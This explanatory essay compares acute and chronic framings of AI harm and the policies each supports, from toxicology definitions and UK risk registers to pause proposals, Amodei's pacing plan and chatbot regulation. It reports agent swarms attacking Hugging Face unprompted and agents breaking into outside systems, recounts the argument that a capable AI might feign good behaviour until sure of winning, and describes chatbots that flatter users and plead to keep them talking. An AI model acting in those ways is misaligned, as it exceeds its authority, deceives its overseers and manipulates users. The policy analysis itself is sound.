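# Acute and Chronic Framings of AI Harm and the Policies They Support

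## What acute and chronic harm mean

Acute and chronic framings are two ways of describing the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or may do. In the acute framing, the harm is a sudden emergency, such as a crippling cyber attack, that someone has to prevent or respond to at once. In the chronic framing, it builds up over years of exposure, like the harm from lead or tobacco. Campaigners, researchers and officials have used both framings to argue for policies ranging from a halt in AI development to gradually stricter rules.

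A minister deciding what to do about AI has to ask whether its harm is more like an acute harm, such as a refinery explosion, or a chronic one, such as lead in the air. The answer affects which officials take charge, how long they can wait for evidence and which policy tools they use. The terms come from medicine and toxicology, and their meaning there helps show where the comparison with AI holds.

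### Exposure and effect

Toxicologists sort exposures by how long they last. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), in its *Glossary*, calls contact with a substance acute if it happens once or lasts no more than 14 days, chronic if it lasts 365 days or more, and intermediate if it falls in between. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses different limits in its *IRIS Glossary*, the list of terms for its chemical risk assessments. It defines an acute exposure as one lasting 24 hours or less, and a chronic exposure as one lasting more than about 10% of a human life span, or roughly eight years. Someone who drinks contaminated water for two years therefore has a chronic exposure by ATSDR's definition and a "longer-term" one by EPA's. But EPA has also used the 14-day and one-year limits, in *What are the terms used to describe the length of exposure*, which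 was for the public in East Palestine, Ohio, after a train derailment there. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) notes that definitions vary considerably between organisations.

The limits are conventions that help an assessor match an exposure to the right safety standard, and nothing in the body changes on the fifteenth day. One chemical can have both an acute and a chronic standard. EPA defines an acute reference dose as roughly the amount a person can take in over a day without appreciable risk, and a chronic reference dose as the amount a person can take in daily for up to a lifetime. A toxicologist can ask what a day of exposure to a solvent does and what thirty years of exposure do, without having to classify the solvent as an acute or a chronic hazard. People arguing about AI often look for a single label for the whole technology instead of asking both questions.

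EPA's acute reference dose also shows why exposure and effect should be treated separately. The exposure lasts a day, but the assessor has to consider any harm it causes over the rest of the person's life. An exposure can be short or long, and its effect can be fast or slow, which gives four combinations.

| | Harm appears suddenly | Harm appears slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief exposure** | A gas leak overcomes workers within minutes | Survivors of the Hiroshima bomb develop leukaemia years after a single burst of radiation |
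| **Long exposure** | A refinery pipe corrodes for 46 years, then ruptures, and the plant explodes | Lead from petrol fumes impairs children's development over years |

Most people have the top-left and bottom-right cells in mind when they say "acute" and "chronic". The usual definitions fit the other cells poorly. LibreTexts' *Glossary* for chemistry students defines an acute effect as one that follows almost immediately after a single or brief exposure, while EPA defines a chronic effect as one that results from a repeated or long exposure. For example, leukaemia caused by one burst of radiation fits neither definition.

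The refinery in the table is real, and it complicates the minister's question because the emergency there had a cause dating back 46 years. On 21 June 2019 an explosion and fire struck the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, reported in *Chemical Safety Board Releases Factual Update and New Animation* (2019) that a pipe elbow appeared to have ruptured after corroding to about half the thickness of a credit card. The leak, which included more than 5,000 pounds of hydrofluoric acid, formed a vapour cloud that ignited two minutes later. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), the board's final report traced the failure to the elbow's composition. The elbow dated from 1973 and contained too much nickel and copper by later standards, so it corroded faster than the pipework around it.

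Some AI risks may also build through gradual changes in working habits and end in a sudden failure. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the risk of serious incidents was growing as people made wider use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and oversaw them less. A related worry is accumulative risk, the possibility that many smaller AI harms together weaken society until it cannot recover.

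Acute harm from AI is damage that occurs in a discrete event and calls for an immediate response. Chronic harm is damage that builds up through repeated or continuous exposure, often unnoticed at first. Latency is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of its harm. The EPA defines it as the time from first exposure to the "manifestation or detection" of an effect, so a harm can seem to have a long latency simply because nobody has looked for it. The analogy with toxicology is limited because AI exposure has no agreed unit like the milligrams toxicologists use to measure dose. Hours of conversation with a chatbot, the share of a firm's decisions made by software, and the number of fake images in circulation are all exposures in some sense, but they can't be added together.

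### From a description to a policy

Framing means describing a problem so that some causes and remedies stand out over others. The standard account comes from Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, who defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text. His definition appears in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. In his account, people use frames to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement on whoever is responsible and suggest a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the Cold War. Reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them to be atheistic aggressors and commended US support for the other side. Accepting that these wars were problems brought a reader much closer to accepting the remedy.

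Talk about AI harm often has the same four parts. Someone who frames the harm as acute typically sees the problem as a coming catastrophe and the cause as companies building systems they cannot control. The moral judgement is that those companies are reckless, and the remedy is to stop them. In a chronic framing, the problem is damage spread thinly across users, workers and institutions, and the cause is wide exposure that nobody monitors. The blame falls on firms that profit while the evidence comes in, and the remedy is limits, warnings and liability rules. Both framings are selective, but both could be accurate at once, about different harms or different stages of one harm.

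Four kinds of remedy come up repeatedly. A pause is a temporary halt to developing or releasing some class of AI systems, as when a company stops training its next model for six months while it tests the current one. A moratorium is a formal suspension, usually legal, that lasts for a set time or until a condition is met, such as a law forbidding training above a certain scale until a regulator approves a safety standard. Pacing slows improvement in AI capabilities without halting development, for instance by capping how much computing power a developer may add each year. Under incremental regulation, lawmakers add and tighten rules as evidence comes in, as with the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) explained in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the bill requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and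 brings data centres under the rules. The government has also promised an amendment committing it to review whether its own services should be covered. Narayan has said that ministers are considering what to add on near misses and on loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight.

A framing does not lead to any of these remedies by itself. A minister who accepts that a disastrous AI incident is possible needs further premises to support a pause. She must believe that the incident would come before slower measures could take effect, and that the damage could not be repaired afterwards at a tolerable cost. She must also believe that somebody has the power to impose the pause on every developer that matters and to check that they have stopped. That last premise is demanding. In his October statement, Narayan said that reducing AI risk may increasingly depend on independent verification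 of what developers claim, and committed the government only to exploring how British hardware expertise could help.

If one of these premises fails, the same framing supports a different policy. When an incident is likely but no one can stop it at the source, it makes sense to prepare emergency teams and back-up systems. Firefighters had to respond to the explosion in Philadelphia, but replacing a piece of pipe during routine maintenance at any time in the previous decades would have prevented it.

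The chronic framing supports gradual rules only if the harm is slow enough for regulators to learn as they go, and mild or reversible enough for the learning period to be acceptable. Some slow harms don't meet these conditions. Past exposure may keep causing damage after the exposure stops, which is known as committed harm. Each year spent collecting evidence then adds harm that no later rule can reduce. Slow harms can also lead to bans, as leaded petrol eventually did.

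### The distinction in the UK's risk registers

In Britain, whether a risk is classed as acute or chronic also determines how officials handle it. Since 2008 the government has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. In August 2023 it narrowed the register to acute risks, which the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* defined as "discrete events requiring an emergency response". The stated reason was to keep the register usable for emergency planners. Chronic risks, the long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, were to be handled separately, through changes to strategy and policy instead of emergency procedures. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) reported that AI was among the risks removed, along with climate change, organised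 crime and antimicrobial resistance.

Risks on the acute list automatically receive assessment and planning that chronic risks may not. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each acute risk, score its impact from 1 to 5, and estimate its likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards or two years for malicious acts. The 2023 edition also set out the capabilities needed for response and recovery, and local bodies that bring the emergency services together use the underlying assessment in their planning.

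In the same 2023 register, the government described AI's risks as "spanning chronic and acute", a phrase Tech Monitor quoted at the time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, objected in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that the register nonetheless left AI out of its acute risks. As examples of acute effects, CLTR said AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. It also argued that, because the register no longer included chronic risks, the government needed to assess them promptly, using a 15 to 25 year horizon and including extreme risks.

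A reasonable reply is that the register lists events rather than their causes. It includes floods but not climate change, and it includes cyber attacks whatever tools the attackers use. Emergency planners prepare for consequences such as power cuts and mass casualties, which look much the same whatever the cause. This reply works for CLTR's own examples, but less well for an event that AI would make possible for the first time, such as a loss of control, because existing entries might not cover it.

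In July 2025 the promised separate process produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks. According to the analysis, ordinary probability-based assessment works poorly for risks so drawn-out and interconnected, so it uses scenarios and workshops about the future instead. Unlike a flood, AI therefore has no likelihood or impact score. The entry on AI concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It covers biased decisions, breaches of privacy, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, lost jobs, a shrinking tax base and rising energy use. Many of these are sudden for the person they happen to. A victim of deepfake fraud can lose her savings in an afternoon, and the damage looks gradual only at the scale of a country. Whether a harm counts as acute or chronic depends partly on whether it is assessed for one person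 or for a whole country.

The analysis also connects AI to two risks on the acute list. Frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon or run more sophisticated cyber attacks. Loss of control does not appear in the entry. Its example measures are mostly research and testing, including the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a separate AI risk register that included loss of control. He made no promise about the next edition. The following month Narayan (2026), in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*,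 said the government was preparing for such scenarios through the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He added that ministers would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. Research, funding and legislation based on evidence are how a government handles a chronic risk, although loss of control could unfold as an emergency.

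The next register came out in July 2026. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. But the officials responsible for each acute risk must now produce evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it and make it worse. This partly addresses CLTR's objection, at least for cyber attacks, which AI makes faster and easier to launch, according to the guide.

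By October the government was planning specifically for an acute AI event. Narayan announced work on how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and the Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the ones governments usually prepare for. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI able to improve itself without human control was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". He called for urgent international agreement on keeping humans in control. He also promised more money for testing and cyber defence, a new Cabinet committee and the passage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but did not announce a pause.

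## The case for treating AI as an emergency

Campaigners, researchers and politicians who see AI as an emergency have been asking for a pause since 2023. Most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. A single failure of a very capable AI system could do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, and might kill everyone.
2. Nobody could undo that damage afterwards.
3. The failure may come without a smaller one beforehand to serve as a warning.
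4. AI capabilities are improving faster than the safeguards that are supposed to control them.
5. Developers therefore have to stop or slow down before the failure happens.

People have made most dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers change the design. If premises 1 and 2 are true, nobody will get the chance to learn from the worst kind of AI failure. Premise 3 matters because a government that could rely on a warning could wait for it before acting. Premise 4 makes waiting dangerous and strengthens the case for a pause, which would achieve much less if safeguards were catching up on their own.

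Premise 3 is the hardest to test. Its defenders point out that an AI system clever enough to plan against its operators would have good reason to behave well until it was sure of winning. They also treat the premise as a rule for planning, much as engineers design a dam for a flood nobody has yet seen. Yet smaller failures have already happened, including break-ins to outside systems by AI agents during tests in 2026. Whether these count against the premise depends on how well a weak system's failures predict a stronger one's.

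Estimates of the danger vary widely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He also saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would exist within a year and be able to overthrow the government. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between two other researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave a chance of around 20% that a runaway acceleration would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. These are personal judgements, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. But Erdil and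 Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough to call for a serious plan.

### What campaigners have asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No leading company stopped training. The demand for a pause depends on Premise 4, because the labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for independent experts to audit, which makes sense only if safety work has fallen behind and can catch up. The signatories also worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and some critics replied that harm already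 happening should come first.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains only premise 1, with no claim about warnings or safeguards and no call for a particular policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it while continuing to train models.

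Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI risk for two decades, refused to sign the March letter because he thought six months was far too little. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them line by line, and so cannot choose what goals a system ends up with. They add that engineers can test a method of control repeatedly on weak systems, but it has to work the first time on a system able to overpower humanity.

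Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which explain why they want an international halt with no end date. Under their proposed treaty, inspectors would monitor any collection of AI chips above a threshold, perhaps as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and governments would be ready to use force to uphold the ban. Their case is weakest if lessons from today's systems carry over to stronger ones, because a shorter halt or a slowdown might then be enough.

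In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new call, this time to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The moratorium would end when both conditions were met, rather than on a set date. The first condition rests on premise 4 and puts the burden of proof on developers. The second has little to do with danger, since even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would need public support.

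US Senator Bernie Sanders combined the two approaches in September 2026 when he called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Tech Times UK reported in *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Premises 1 and 2 could support the ban at any time. The immediate halt also requires a strong form of premise 4, that safeguards already lag so far behind that further development is too dangerous. Within about a week, the head of a leading AI company also asked the industry to slow down, though not to stop.

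### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He compares the idea to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was more worried about how slowly political institutions move.

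Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

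Both developments support premise 4. But the incident is in tension with premise 3, because Amodei treats it as a warning and wants every company to behave as if the failure had been its own. This may make his argument easier to accept for people who doubt that disaster would arrive unannounced. Others could reply that a further warning will come before anything worse, and that the industry can act then. His estimate of six to twelve months counts against this reply, because if he is right about the speed, the next incident could itself be the catastrophe.

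He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
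3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

### The White House accord

*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by the night of 12 September, the day the essay appeared. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. Washington then called it a hoax, according to Parekh's later *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

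Even so, on 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The terms appear in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
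2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

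The accord's outside evaluator covers part of Amodei's first step, and its regular meetings could be a start on his second. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can train new models, and the accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore the layers. The signatories addressed the worry that safeguards are weak, but not the worry that capabilities are advancing too fast for safeguards to keep up.

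### Why Amodei rejects a halt

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary steps to law. He outlined five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, give the details:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
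- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one.
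- **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, a company may not train or deploy it unless safety and security have improved to match.

Governments could also pace AI by limiting the computing power that companies spend on research. Amodei is open to this but prefers the thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Under a threshold rule, a company can go ahead once it solves its safety problem, while a cap on computing power would make it wait however safe its models are.

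A regulator with these powers could stop a company's training run, which would be a pause for that company. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

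The last of these reasons separates Amodei most clearly from Yudkowsky and Soares. All three think safeguards lag behind capabilities, but Amodei expects the safeguards to catch up fairly soon if developers slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay but disputed that timetable in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

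Amodei faces this difficulty too. Parekh notes that, by Amodei's own estimate, US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the US alone slowed down for a year or two, it would use up that lead. To gain the time Amodei wants, the US would also have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down voluntarily. He favours tighter export controls to slow China and talks to persuade it, though Lifland complains that the November essay says little about international agreement.

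### Objections and replies

Patel responded to Sanders's demand by asking, "Pause to do what?" He argued that a halt could even make an AI takeover more likely, Tech Times UK reported. In 2023, Amodei thought nobody could answer that question, but advocates of slowing down now have several answers. Amodei regards current models as an almost endless source of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails. Christiano would pause progress on the algorithms behind frontier AI while companies focused on security and alignment. Lifland would use the time to negotiate with China.

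These answers address the question better than they address Patel's fear of making things worse. A halt that bound only careful developers could let careless ones take the lead. Companies that kept buying chips during a halt in training could also make a sudden leap once it ended. An advocate of pausing has to say who it would cover, what work would continue and how it would end. The October 2025 call includes conditions for ending its ban, but does not specify who would decide when the world had met them.

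Almost everyone in the debate worries that rivals might not stop. Lifland proposes pausing research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying very hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. The plan assumes that a pause by one country can only be temporary, and it risks some of the American lead on a negotiation that may fail.

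Others think people exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, observes that four of the people supposedly trapped in this arms race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. The quick endorsements of Amodei's September essay fit her point. Companies have found it harder to act on what they endorse. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models one day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on self-improvement.

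There are fewer signs of agreement between countries, though the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty. That advice is hard to reconcile with tighter export controls, which Amodei wants in any case.

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, agrees that AI should slow down but doesn't think AI companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that embedded supervision works in banking because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before its collapse. They would sit beside far better-paid Anthropic staff and eventually apply for jobs like theirs. Karpf (2026) summarises his alternative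 in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which is to hold companies liable when their products hack other people's systems. Firms that feared ruinous fines would slow down on their own.

Amodei's November essay partly addresses this. He now wants mandatory tests by bodies that can block a model, and a federal law that sets a minimum states can exceed. He would also keep existing liability in full, although he does not think it is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. A court can make a company pay for a hacked database, but if premises 1 and 2 of the emergency argument are right, the worst failure would leave no one able to collect damages. Karpf's remedy could still help prevent that failure if penalties for small incidents made companies more careful in general. However, this would require small incidents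 to come first, which premise 3 calls into doubt.

Karpf also doubts that Amodei's principles can survive his commercial interests, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's flotation. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. In a related complaint, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

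Anthropic can point to some costly decisions in reply. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for catching misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. But its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company. Its waiting period before using a new model to improve the next one is also only 14 days, while its CEO, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the 14-day period may grow.

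The argument for slowing down can be right even if its author has a commercial motive, and Karpf accepts the conclusion while distrusting the author. But the motive makes voluntary promises less reliable, because a company can drop them when they become expensive. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's strategy of raising the field's standards by leading it also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

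Some people who accept all five steps would still rather pause later. They argue that a pause just before the danger point would give safety researchers the most capable models to work with. They also think the public will tolerate only so much pausing, and that an early pause followed by no disaster might discredit the idea. One objection in the November debate that Patel published was that if the world paused now, "people still won't understand what's at stake".

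People who want an immediate pause doubt that anyone would recognise the last safe moment to start one. Governments would need time to agree terms and set up inspections, and companies would keep training models in the meantime. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats the ability to hold back AI development as one of three things safety depends on, along with progress in safety methods and the ability to evaluate risk. If restraint is an ability, practice might improve it, and a first pause could make a second one easier. The Covid pandemic is a mixed precedent, because governments learned to produce vaccines quickly but many people became less willing to accept another lockdown.

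The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a product. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh. Stopping training would be harder, because it happens inside companies and rivals abroad could continue. A ban on releases alone might increase the danger, since companies could keep improving models that fewer outsiders could examine. Inspectors, chip monitoring and an agreement with China would all take time to arrange, so even people who want to pause at the last moment have reason to start now.

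## The case for treating AI harm as damage that builds up

Many people who want stricter rules for AI are not expecting a sudden disaster. They think that AI products already harm people gradually, and that governments should treat those products much as they treat medicines, cars or cigarettes. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. AI is already harming people.
2. The harm reaches many people in small doses, so most cases attract little notice.
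3. Its causes are the way companies design their products and the way they make money.
4. Governments should therefore monitor the harm, set rules for product design, hold companies liable and tighten the rules as they learn more.

If the harm comes in small doses, each doctor or teacher sees only a few cases, and somebody has to collect reports before a pattern appears. This is the argument for monitoring. The argument for design rules and liability depends on the claim that today's products and business models cause the harm. A halt in training new models would leave both unchanged, whereas a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to change its product.

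Many children use chatbots. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports survey data from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of media. Nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, and by age 13 nearly three-quarters had. Most said they used chatbots for help with homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. If chatbots seriously harmed one child in a thousand, a large school might have a single case, and its teachers would have no way of knowing that thousands of other schools had one too.

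Some of the damage is sudden and irreversible, even when the exposure is long. In the best-known cases, teenagers killed themselves after long relationships with chatbots, so "chronic" describes the exposure better than the outcome.

### Early replies to the pause letter

Some of the first critics of the March 2023 pause letter were researchers whose work it cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They thought that talk of powerful digital minds hid the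 exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms.

The four wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

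Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, addressed the letter's questions one by one in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that each question described a speculative danger and overlooked a related one that was already present.

| Danger in the letter | Danger that Narayanan and Kapoor saw already |
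|---|---|
| Machines flood the media with propaganda | People trust false answers; the news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool |
| AI takes everyone's job | AI companies use artists' work without paying; workers earn under $2 an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT |
| Nonhuman minds replace humanity | Users get chatbots to leak confidential details; hackers could turn AI assistants against their owners |

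They preferred to rely on product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for different uses, such as search engines and medical applications. They pointed out that a pause would do nothing about models already in use. They also thought it would fail, because language models cost far less to develop than nuclear weapons or human cloning, the technologies to which the letter's supporters compared AI. Many people also knew how to build language models, and a 2020 MacBook could already run a small one.

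Narayanan and Kapoor were right that connecting models to outside systems would create new risks. In 2026, AI agents did break into some outside systems. They were less right to say that the letter exaggerated what AI could do, because agents that attack a major platform without being asked are closer to the letter's picture of AI than to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination as the real threats.

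All these critics believed that alarm about the future distracts people from present harm. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the long-term worries valid but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention. The political record since then gives this claim only limited support. US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots by August 2026, while demands for a halt were growing, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The competing alarm did not stop them from introducing these bills, though they might have done more without it.

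### Chatbots as a public health problem

Most of those bills deal with particular dangers, such as conversations about suicide. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor and visiting scholar at the Brookings Institution, wants a single system modelled on the regulation of drugs and medical devices. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) applies this system to companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and to general products such as ChatGPT when they have companion features.

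Bernstein describes three layers of harm. The most visible comes from a lack of safeguards. Some chatbots have encouraged users to harm themselves, held sexual conversations with minors or fed delusions. Underlying that is a business model in which companies profit from keeping people talking. Designers give chatbots human voices and invented life stories, make them flatter users, and even have them plead when someone tries to leave. The slowest harm is to social skills. Children learn to deal with other people partly through quarrels and embarrassment, which they can avoid with a companion that is always available and reassuring. Adults may lose social skills they already have.

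Bernstein does not expect companies to fix this themselves, since a firm that made its chatbot less addictive would lose users to its rivals. A rule that bound every firm would remove that disadvantage. US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend it for medical use. She would have them look at its actual effect on health instead. Her framework includes several measures, some of which are already in state laws or bills.

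| Instrument | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Approval before launch | The company shows that its chatbot has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships |
| Compulsory reporting | The company tells a regulator about harmful effects and changes in use, such as hours per user; schools might have to report too |
| Recall | The regulator can order a harmful chatbot off the market until the company fixes it |
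| Age limit | The company may not offer minors a chatbot that simulates a human relationship |
| Duty of loyalty | The company may not put engagement ahead of its users' wellbeing |

Bernstein considers recall the most urgent, because so many chatbots are already on the market. Carmakers usually recall faulty vehicles themselves, knowing that an agency could order them to, and they can now fix some faults with software updates. A chatbot company could switch off a harmful feature the same way. If a foreign company refused, officials could require Apple and Google to remove its app from their American stores. No US agency can yet order a recall of companion chatbots, and Bernstein leaves open whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission or a new body should get that power.

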